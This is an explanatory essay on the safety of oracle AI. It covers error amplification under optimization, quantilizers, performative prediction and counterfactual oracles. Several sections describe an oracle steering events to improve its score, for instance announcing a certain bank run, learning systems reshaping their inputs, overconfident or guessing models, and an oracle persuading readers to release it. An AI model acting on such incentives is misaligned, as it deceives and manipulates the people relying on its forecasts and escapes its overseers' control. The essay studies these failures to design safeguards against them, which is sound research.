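An oracle required to state what it left out can't list everything, so it would have to choose which omissions to mention and could leave out the important one again. A fixed form that the oracle fills in for every plan works better. The form might cover who should not receive the vaccine, which alternatives the oracle rejected and which studies disagree, and require the oracle to write "not known" where it doesn't know. Readers can then easily spot a blank, and an honest oracle can't write "not known" to hide something it knows. Kamenica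 and Gentzkow mention a related safeguard used by medical journals, which require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Registration makes it harder to change the design once results come in.

The flight experiment gives some support for fixed formats. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models' recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and those of two OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. This was an easy test, because there were only two flights and the model was given both, whereas a table of vaccines can leave one out. Comparing prices also doesn't help someone who shouldn't buy any of the products. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the ten models promoted payday loans to people in financial distress in 95.8% of replies.

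A form also covers only what its designers thought of. The ministry's form would have a line for pregnant women because doctors already know to ask about them. For a danger nobody has met before, the ministry would have to rely on an open question at the end, and on the oracle realizing that the ministry would want to know about it.

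## How much harm can a small error in an answer do?

An oracle can be honest, understand the question, leave out nothing it knows and still be slightly wrong. In the ministry's case, an error of 0.1 in the number of people each patient infects meant about 265 new cases instead of the expected 36. How far an error grows depends largely on what people do with the answer. The error can grow if they base a long plan on the answer, search many plans for the one with the best score, or use a score that omits something they value.

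### Errors that add up

Suppose the oracle writes a plan with 100 steps, and each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each step to be right 99.9% of the time.

If the mistakes share a cause, such as a false belief about how the disease spreads, the steps tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, 99% of plans are flawless and 1% are wrong at every step. Flawless plans are therefore more likely than if the mistakes were independent, but failures are much worse.

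Later steps in a plan can correct a wrong one if somebody notices the error in time to undo the damage and the check doesn't rely on the same mistake. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. If a check after each step finds and fixes 90% of errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance that the whole plan works rises from 37% to about 90%.

The harm also depends on whether the errors push in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 weekly vaccine orders is off by 1,000 doses. If each is equally likely to be too large or too small, the stockpile typically ends up about 10,000 doses off, because random errors partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of their number. If every order is too small, the shortfall is 100,000. If each order also corrects half of the existing gap, the gap settles at around 1,150 doses for random errors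 and 2,000 for one-sided ones.

One-sided errors are hard to notice when each one looks reasonable on its own. Yudkowsky (2015) raised this worry about systems that predict what their operators would say instead of asking them. Suppose the minister has a 1% chance of making a vital objection at each of 100 steps. Silence is the most likely outcome at every step, so a program that acts on the most likely outcome never stops, and each of its predictions has a 99% chance of being right. But the chance that the real minister would stay silent through all 100 steps is only 37%. The program could avoid this mistake by asking the oracle for the probability that she would object at some point, which is 63%.

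### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The ministry may also ask the oracle to score many plans and pick the best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this tends to select a plan whose score is too high, even if the scores are right on average. If three plans are all worth zero, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three scores will average 0.85.

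When plans really do differ, a high score reflects both quality and luck. Let *V* be a plan's true value and *X* the error in its score, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of a plan with score *s* is

*s* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)) = *s*/2.

So half of the winner's expected score is error. On average, the best of 100 plans scores 3.55 and has a true value of 1.77, while the best of 10,000 scores 5.45 and has a true value of 2.72. The larger search finds a better plan, but that plan's score overstates its value by more.

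In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A plan that is far better than the rest will probably be chosen without luck.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism." In the example, this halves every score. An oracle that calculates the posterior correctly has already made this adjustment, so its estimate of the top plan's value is right on average. The adjustment can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose a novel plan scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and a familiar plan scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1.6, so the ministry should choose the familiar plan.

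However, the oracle needs an accurate estimate of how large its errors are. If it estimates their variance as 0.25 when it is really 1, it will multiply the scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and predict a value of 2.84 for the best of 100 plans. Good calibration on ordinary questions provides only limited reassurance, because a search for the highest score tends to find unusual plans, on which the oracle may make larger errors.

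### When searching harder stops helping

When errors are normally distributed, a larger search still finds better plans. But if a small share of errors are huge, a larger search can find worse ones. Suppose that, besides the usual random error, one score in 1,000 contains a blunder that adds 100 to 10,000 points. If the ministry compares ten plans, the chance that any score contains a blunder is only about 1%, and the winner's true value averages about 1.1. If it compares 100,000 plans, about 100 scores contain blunders, and the plan with the largest blunder wins. That plan's true value averages about zero, the same as a plan picked at random. Without the blunders, the winner's true value would have averaged about 3.1.

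Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding some size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size increases. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity.

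The theorem assumes that true values have a finite average, that errors are independent of them, and that errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true values. Under these assumptions, as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the plans that reach it falls back to the average of all plans. A very high score is then far more likely to come from an enormous error than from a good plan with a moderate error.

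Kwa and colleagues also proved that the expected true value of the selected plans grows without limit if the errors have a light enough tail and are independent of the true values, and if the true values have no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the scores of very good and very bad plans are exact, but those of middling plans, with true values between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. No plan's score is too high or too low on average, and the errors have light tails. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to middling plans, because a large overestimate of a middling plan is much more common than an excellent plan. The top-scoring plan therefore typically has a true value of at most 1, however many plans the ministry compares.

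The paper by Kwa and colleagues is mainly about training on human ratings, where developers often penalize a model for straying too far from its original behavior. It shows that this penalty can fail when the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave as before almost all the time and occasionally produce an output with an enormous, undeserved score. The scores from two openly available scoring models were mostly consistent with light tails. That is reassuring about those two models only if their errors are independent of the answers' true quality, and the errors of real scoring models probably are not.

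### Objectives that leave things out

A score can be perfectly accurate about everything it covers and still lead people to a bad plan. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies systems that optimize only some of the things people value. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of all four, but the system is told to increase only the first two. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100.

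Starting from high diversity and well-being, the system might go through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | What the system optimizes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system makes things better by everyone's standard. Then its score keeps rising while the total falls below its starting level, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

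Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, this decline always happens eventually and the total can fall below any chosen level. People must value more of every attribute, and resources must be limited, so that gains in one attribute eventually reduce others. Changing the world further in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further gain is worth less or takes more resources. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Finally, the system must keep optimizing the same incomplete objective indefinitely.

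The last condition makes the theorem less alarming for a ministry that asks once about 20 policies and picks one, because the ministry may never get past the stage where everything improves. The theorem applies more directly to a program that keeps asking the oracle how to reduce infections further and carries out each answer.

Omissions from the score also bias it in one direction. If the score ignores children's schooling, every plan that closes schools looks better than it is, and the longer the closure, the larger the error. Averaging the results from several oracles reduces random errors, but not this one if they all use the same score. A shared omission can therefore align errors without any intention behind them, which weakens one argument for oracles without goals, that serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

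### Declining to answer

An oracle can avoid some errors by declining to answer, but whether it should depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining earns zero, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The oracle should therefore answer when *p* is above 50% if *c* is 1, but only when *p* is above 90% if *c* is 9. A test that gives points for right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones rewards guessing every time.

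Some leading models still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and refusals, so the rate isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

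The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures we can work out roughly how often some of the models were wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4.6% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2.1% | 4% |

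Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, at 67, because it answers the most questions correctly. But if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, it scores 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions, while Carbon scores about 17 and Argon about 29. A health ministry might reasonably prefer a model that answers fewer questions correctly. However, these questions test recall of facts, many of which a ministry's oracle could look up.

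Declining to answer protects the ministry only if the model can identify the answers it is likely to get wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, so it made roughly nine times as many errors as its confidence implied. In a chain of ten independent steps, 98% accuracy per step would make all ten right 82% of the time, while 82% accuracy per step would make all ten right only 14% of the time. A rule to answer only when at least 90% confident would hardly have helped, because the model's stated confidence was above 90% for almost all its answers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

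Other results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence by squared error. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, but one person is a weak baseline. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models weren't always better.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a much narrower task, judging which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. The paper also cites Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate examples tend to have calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximize a reward become overconfident. If so, overconfidence is another error that goes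 in one direction, and asking several reward-trained models won't cancel it out.

Questions at the edge of human knowledge are closer to what people would ask a powerful oracle. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then estimate its chance for each. They removed 13 after an audit and asked the model to settle the other 87. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. Such estimates are useful for deciding what to try first, but too unreliable to show that any particular answer is right.

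### Choosing at random among good plans

If the highest score is likely to contain the largest error, the ministry can settle for a lower one. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), introduced one such method, the quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor was concerned about systems that maximize an incomplete goal, such as a program that makes money on the stock market even if that causes a crash.

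A quantilizer starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as plans human experts would write. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, with each plan's chance proportional to how often the source produces it. If *q* is 10%, it picks each plan in the top tenth ten times as often as the source would, and never picks the rest. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of a plan taken directly from the source. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even if nobody can calculate it or knows which plans are dangerous.

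Suppose one expert plan in 10,000 would be a disaster. With *q* at 10%, the chance of choosing a disaster is at most one in 1,000. Always taking the highest-scoring plan gives no such guarantee, because the disasters might have the highest scores. In the earlier example, where one score in 1,000 contains a blunder, a quantilizer would pick a plan with such a score about 1% of the time, whereas the highest-scoring of 100,000 plans would almost certainly have one.

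This safety reduces performance somewhat. With normally distributed values and errors, a random plan from the top tenth has an average true value of about 1.24, compared with 2.72 for the best of 10,000. A smaller *q* improves the average plan but weakens the guarantee. If *q* is one in 10,000, the guarantee no longer rules out that disaster is certain in the example above. The method also works poorly for problems that ordinary plans almost never solve, such as finding one of the million working genetic sequences among 10³⁰. Any *q* small enough to make success likely would make the guarantee meaningless.

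The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, 100 independent choices have almost a 10% chance of at least one. If experts often write harmful plans, perhaps because their whole profession shares a mistake, a quantilizer can make those plans up to 1/*q* times as common.

### Steps that people can undo

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists quantilizers among proposals to limit how strongly a system optimizes, along with work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They considered a rule that keeps everything outside the stated objective unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but it's hard to protect many things that nobody has written down.

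They also considered letting people revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might destroy something valuable before the first review. But if the system never wastes resources, people can give it the attributes that currently matter most, let it make a small change and then choose again. Each change is guaranteed to help if it is small enough and some attributes matter more than others. In the recommendation example, the designers could stop partway, when the total is 20.

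This suggests asking an oracle for the next step instead of a 100-step plan, and choosing steps that people can measure and reverse. If the ministry relaxes its controls and then counts new cases after four rounds of infection, it will find about 122 instead of the 81 the oracle predicted. It can then restore the controls long before new cases reach 265. It can also try a vaccine in one district first, although it can't take back the doses already given there.

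A preference for reversible steps can mislead too. People may die while the ministry waits, even though waiting looks like the easiest choice to reverse, and a temporary school closure can do lasting harm to a child's education. The ministry may also have to ask the oracle which steps it can reverse, and a small error in that answer could remove the protection that small steps were meant to provide.

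## Can a prediction change the events it predicts?

If the ministry relaxes its controls and then counts new cases, it can see how wrong the oracle's forecast was. The count is harder to interpret if the forecast changed people's behavior. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and later looks wrong because the measures worked. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, and then nobody has an obvious reason to question it because it looks right.

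### When several forecasts would be correct

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine an oracle that investors trust completely. If it predicts that share prices will rise, investors buy and push prices up, while a predicted fall makes them sell and pushes prices down. Either forecast would be correct, as with the earlier forecasts about overflowing hospitals.

An example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, puts numbers on this. A newspaper's AI announces the probability *q* of a run on a bank, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

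*r*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is a fixed point, meaning *r*(*q*) = *q*. There are three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper announces 50%, the true probability becomes 47.6%. If it publishes that correction, the probability falls again, and further corrections take it toward 10%. If it instead announces 70%, the probability becomes 71.8%, and corrections lead toward 90%. A forecast of 60% is also correct, but if the newspaper announces a number even slightly above or below it, corrections lead away from 60%, toward 90% or 10%.

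For some questions, no published forecast can be correct. Suppose a ministry will close schools if the forecast chance of hospitals overflowing is above 50%, and keep them open otherwise. The true chance is 10% with schools closed and 80% with them open. Any forecast up to 50% makes the chance 80%, and any higher forecast makes it 10%, so every forecast is wrong. This can happen only because the ministry's reaction changes abruptly at 50%. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* recounts, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed in 1954 that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions change continuously with the prediction.

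### Why a reward for accuracy can favor predictable outcomes

Under the squared-error penalty described earlier, a forecaster that believes *p* and announces *q* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². When the announcement affects the event, *p* becomes *r*(*q*), and the forecaster can change the first term as well as the second. The first term is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the outcome is certain. The forecaster can therefore reduce its expected penalty by choosing an announcement that makes the event easier to predict.

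In the bank example, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, and an honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09. But if the oracle announces that a run is certain, the true probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available. An oracle that minimizes its penalty would therefore make this announcement, even if it had no preference about what happens to the bank. The bank would then very likely fail, and the oracle would have overstated its own belief by more than five percentage points.

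Rubi and Johannes worry about the same incentive on a much larger scale. Life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile AI. How far an oracle could push the world in that direction depends on what people would do after reading its answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that people usually won't follow a forecast that they will do something that hurts them, because they can do something else. This offers some protection, but not when each person who expects others to follow the forecast does better by following it too. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run is wise to withdraw early, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

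### How steering can arise without intent

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence their targets. One of its examples is a lender that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the theory, each possible model produces its own data, because people act on its predictions. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces itself. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces.

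The two standards can lead to different forecasts. Suppose, in a version of the paper's coin-tossing example, that the chance of a vaccination campaign meeting its target is 60% plus one fifth of the announced probability. The stable forecast is 75%, since 60 + 75/5 = 75. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true chance is then only about 77%. The optimal forecast has a lower expected penalty (0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast) because exaggerating slightly makes success more certain.

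Developers can reach a stable forecast by repeatedly retraining the model on the results, even if they aren't looking for one. If they announce 70% and 74% of such campaigns succeed, the next forecasts will be 74%, 74.8% and so on toward 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the model's penalty function is well behaved and people's reactions aren't too sensitive to changes in the model. Without these conditions, the forecasts may never settle. When there are several stable forecasts, as in the bank example, the starting forecast determines which one retraining reaches.

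*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, explores how a machine built only to predict events could steer them without anyone intending it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes one way this could happen within a single calculation. To predict the world, the machine simulates people who consult a prediction machine. That simulated machine simulates another, and so on until one crashes and gives no answer. Each layer moves the forecast one step closer to a fixed point, much as retraining does. The machine doesn't need to recognize that it is simulating itself for this to happen.

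Selecting between forecasters can have a similar effect. Suppose developers test two honest forecasters on many banks like the one above. One tends to settle on 60%, for an average penalty of 0.24, and the other on 90%, for an average penalty of 0.09. If the developers keep the one with the lower penalty, they unknowingly choose the forecaster whose predictions lead to more bank runs.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used simple simulations, including one of content recommendation, to test whether learning systems would improve their results by changing the inputs they received, for instance by changing users' tastes or driving some users away. Systems trained by meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a system learns, sometimes did so, as did systems using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Both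 passed the tests when the researchers added a countermeasure. Such small simulations can show that a training method creates the incentive, but not how often a large model would act on it.

When a language model first learns to predict text, its predictions can't affect the text, because people have already written it. Predictions can affect the results they are judged against if developers choose between versions of a model by how accurate each version's forecasts turned out to be after users read them, or train on text that people wrote in response to a model's answers.

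An oracle can have a good record and still steer the events it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy normally counts in a predictor's favor, even if nobody understands the reason for it. If an oracle is influential, the reason for its accuracy matters more than its record.

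Much of the research on performative prediction has a different aim from oracle safety. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. A lender may reasonably want that, but an oracle that optimizes its score this way will influence events to improve it. Avoiding this can mean accepting a very poor score, which may be worthwhile for an oracle. Suppose an event's true chance always ends up 80% of the way from 50% to the forecast. Only a forecast of 50% stays correct, and its expected penalty of 0.25 is the worst of any forecast. Announcing that the event is certain makes its chance 90% and reduces the penalty to 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise describes cases in which methods that look for a stable model find the one that performs worst on the data it brings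 about, and treats them as a reason to look beyond stability.

### Can a better scoring rule fix the incentive?

The theory of scoring rules was developed on the assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event being predicted. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that makes this assumption explicitly, and notes that most later work makes it too.

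Oesterheld and colleagues dropped that assumption. They found that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, people could react in a way that leaves only one correct forecast but gives an incorrect one a better expected score. They also found that when reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct once people have reacted to it, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

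The error is limited, though, by how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, suppose each extra point in the forecast moves the true probability by at most *a* points. The best-scoring forecast then differs from the truth by at most *a* times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the vaccination example, *a* is 0.2 and the forecast of 83.3% is 33.3 points from 50%, so the limit is 6.7 points, which equals the actual error. An oracle whose forecasts barely affect events therefore has little reason to misreport. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random reactions to the forecast, the distance between the announced and true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged 0.10.

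For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by penalizing errors very unevenly. The rule might penalize a small mistake near 67% vastly more than the same mistake near 50%, so a system trained with it might learn to forecast well only in some ranges. The rule also makes the oracle favor either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

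Chan (2022) is more hopeful. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation in a model with yes-or-no forecasts and audits. However, Oesterheld and colleagues say that Chan assumes people's reactions take particular mathematical forms.

The more promising remedy in the 2023 paper is to change how a system learns from its score. Developers can treat the outcome as given and adjust the forecast to match it, without rewarding the system for making the outcome more predictable. This removes the incentive to cause a bank run. Under suitable conditions, repeated adjustments lead to a fixed point, but which one they lead to depends on arbitrary factors such as the first forecast, so an unlucky first forecast could still cause a bank run.

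### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed giving the oracle a reward only when nobody reads its answer. (They also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of permitted answers.)

Suppose the ministry wants a forecast of some quantity *F*, such as the number of new cases in March. The oracle produces an answer *o*, and a random device then decides whether an erasure event *E* occurs, which it does with a small probability. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then does the ministry read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the end of March, and scores it against the number of cases that actually occurred. With *I*ₑ equal to 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* a proper scoring rule, the reward is

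*R* = *I*ₑ · *S*(*F*, *o*).

Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, the oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times 𝔼[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*]. That probability is a fixed positive number, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. If *S* is minus the squared error, the rest is

𝔼[−(*F* − *o*)² | *E*] = −Var(*F* | *E*) − (*o* − 𝔼(*F* | *E*))².

In an erasure nobody reads *o*, so *o* can't affect *F*, and the first term is again out of the oracle's control. The second term is zero only when *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*). The oracle's best answer is therefore its honest expectation of what will happen if nobody reads that answer. The same argument works for any scoring rule that rewards honest reports of an expected value. The ministry can also ask several questions at once by adding up their scores.

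Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle could talk its way out of confinement and would get the maximum reward for doing so. Under their design, an answer that would persuade its readers to release the oracle earns nothing extra, because the oracle shuts down with zero reward before they see it. The proof requires that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring system and that it cares only about this reward. Training a network with the reward doesn't guarantee that the network will care only about it.

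One test of the design used a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw them, each company's profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of its forecast. The network learned only from the forecasts that nobody saw. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on the published ones.

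If a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6. When that forecast is published, investors react and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If 7.8 were published instead, the company would earn 8.88. The forecast that stays correct after publication is 10.5, the solution of *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. In this experiment, every company with a positive profit earns 30% more than its published forecast, so the oracle is consistently wrong about actual profits, even though it was trained to predict profits without a published forecast and does so correctly.

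### What causal diagrams show

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed how to detect such incentives with diagrams in which arrows connect the system's answer, the state of the world and the reward. They proved that, once any information that is no use to the system has been removed from the diagram, the system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. The system can exert that influence through its answer only if a chain also leads from the answer to that thing.

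| Arrangement | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle with a reward for accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

Unlike an ordinary oracle, the counterfactual oracle never has both the incentive and the means to change the world at the same time.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams a counterfactual oracle as two copies of the world. The oracle's answer affects the real copy, but its reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer. The paper also diagrams ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from labeled examples. Such a system has no incentive to steer events if the labels don't depend on its answers. But a stock predictor does have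 that incentive if its labels come from prices recorded after people traded on its predictions.

The diagrams let designers check a design before building it and see which connection causes the problem. They can't reveal a connection that the designers forgot to draw. They also represent the system as an agent that acts as if it were maximizing its training reward, and a trained network may not act that way.

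### What the counterfactual oracle can't answer

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Jobst Heitzig, who wrote the paper on set-valued oracles, objects that this is the wrong situation to predict, because people who ask a question already know they will read the answer. His objection is strong when the ministry wants to know how many hospital beds it will need after publishing a forecast, but weaker when the ministry is deciding whether to act at all. If it would do nothing without a warning, "40,000 cases if you don't read this" may be the forecast it needs, although it also needs to know what will happen if it does act.

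The question must also have an answer that the automatic system can check after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer, so the ministry would have to try some treatments without the oracle's advice. Training could also be slow. If one question in 100 leads to an erasure, the ministry has to ask 500,000 questions to collect 5,000 training examples, and a question about next year takes a year to score.

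Erasures are hardest to tolerate for the most important questions. A ministry that loses an answer during an epidemic will want to ask again, perhaps in different words. If it acts on the second answer, the automatic system will score the first answer against an outcome that the second has already influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle. Rubi and Johannes add that the answers to different questions can be logically connected. For example, an oracle that publishes a forecast of a company's dividend leaks its hidden forecast of the company's profit.

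Several counterfactual oracles can restore the fixed points even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose two firms each ask their own oracle about the company that would earn 6, and investors respond to the average of the forecasts they can see. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, investors still see the second's, *b*, so the first oracle's best answer is 4.2 + 0.6*b*. Likewise, the second's best answer is 4.2 + 0.6*a*, where *a* is the first's forecast. Both equations hold only if both forecasts are 10.5, which is the fixed point the design was supposed to avoid. If the oracles were forecasting the bank run instead, their forecasts could match at 10%, 60% or 90%.

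One response is to have the oracle describe a world in which no oracle exists or can exist. Rubi and Johannes think this is necessary to prevent such interactions, but they don't know how to train for it, because no random device can produce such a world for people to observe. That world would also differ greatly from ours, since people and ordinary software make influential predictions too. Another option is to ask what would happen if a simple system with fixed forecasts replaced the oracle. This world is closer to the real one, though somebody still has to choose the forecasts.

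In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds the imaginary world into the machine. Its designers specify a model that differs from the real world in chosen ways, and the machine works out its best output within that model. Holtman uses this method to construct a counterfactual oracle, among other designs.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, but tries to keep it from choosing between fixed points (predictions that stay correct when people react to them). The oracle instead reports a range, which should remain correct even if readers act on only part of it. A rule set in advance requires the smallest such range.

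For the company, the range would run from 6, the profit with no forecast, to 10.5, the figure that repeated corrections would reach. This assumes that investors who see a range never react more extremely than they would to some single number within it. If people's reactions don't depend on the forecast, the range shrinks to a single answer.

The rule gives the oracle no choice of answer, but it can omit possibilities that matter. In one of Heitzig's examples, an entrepreneur asks how likely a new business is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be correct once announced. With no forecast, the chance is 40%, and repeatedly correcting the forecast from there brings it down to 10%. Under the same assumption about reactions, the smallest range is 10% to 40%, so the entrepreneur doesn't learn that a forecast of 80% or 90% would also have been correct.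 A second version of the rule includes every fixed point and gives a range of 10% to 90%. This version treats all the fixed points alike, but its range is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to invest.

### Oracles that ignore their own influence

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it chooses its answer without considering the answer's effects. Such an oracle can model investors' tendency to follow forecasts and still treat the world as unaffected by its own forecast. Under that assumption, only one answer is correct, and the oracle has no incentive to use its answer to influence events.

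They worry mainly that training on historical data doesn't determine whether an oracle will be like this, since its answers had no effect on past events. They draw three distinctions between systems that could look identical in training.

A *factual* oracle predicts the real world, and a *counterfactual* oracle predicts what the world would be like without the oracle's influence. Predicting an imaginary world doesn't by itself make an oracle safe, because it might still choose its answer for the effect it will have on the real world. Similarly, a person asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows that neither exists, but may give the answer that will impress their friends.

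A *myopic*, or short-sighted, oracle maximizes only its score on the current question. One that maximizes its total score over time might give a misleading answer now so that people ask easier questions later. An oracle scored on its number of correct answers benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one scored on making few errors may do best if people stop asking. Making an oracle myopic removes these incentives, but not the incentive to make the current forecast come true. A counterfactual oracle that isn't myopic could also distort its answers to get easier questions.

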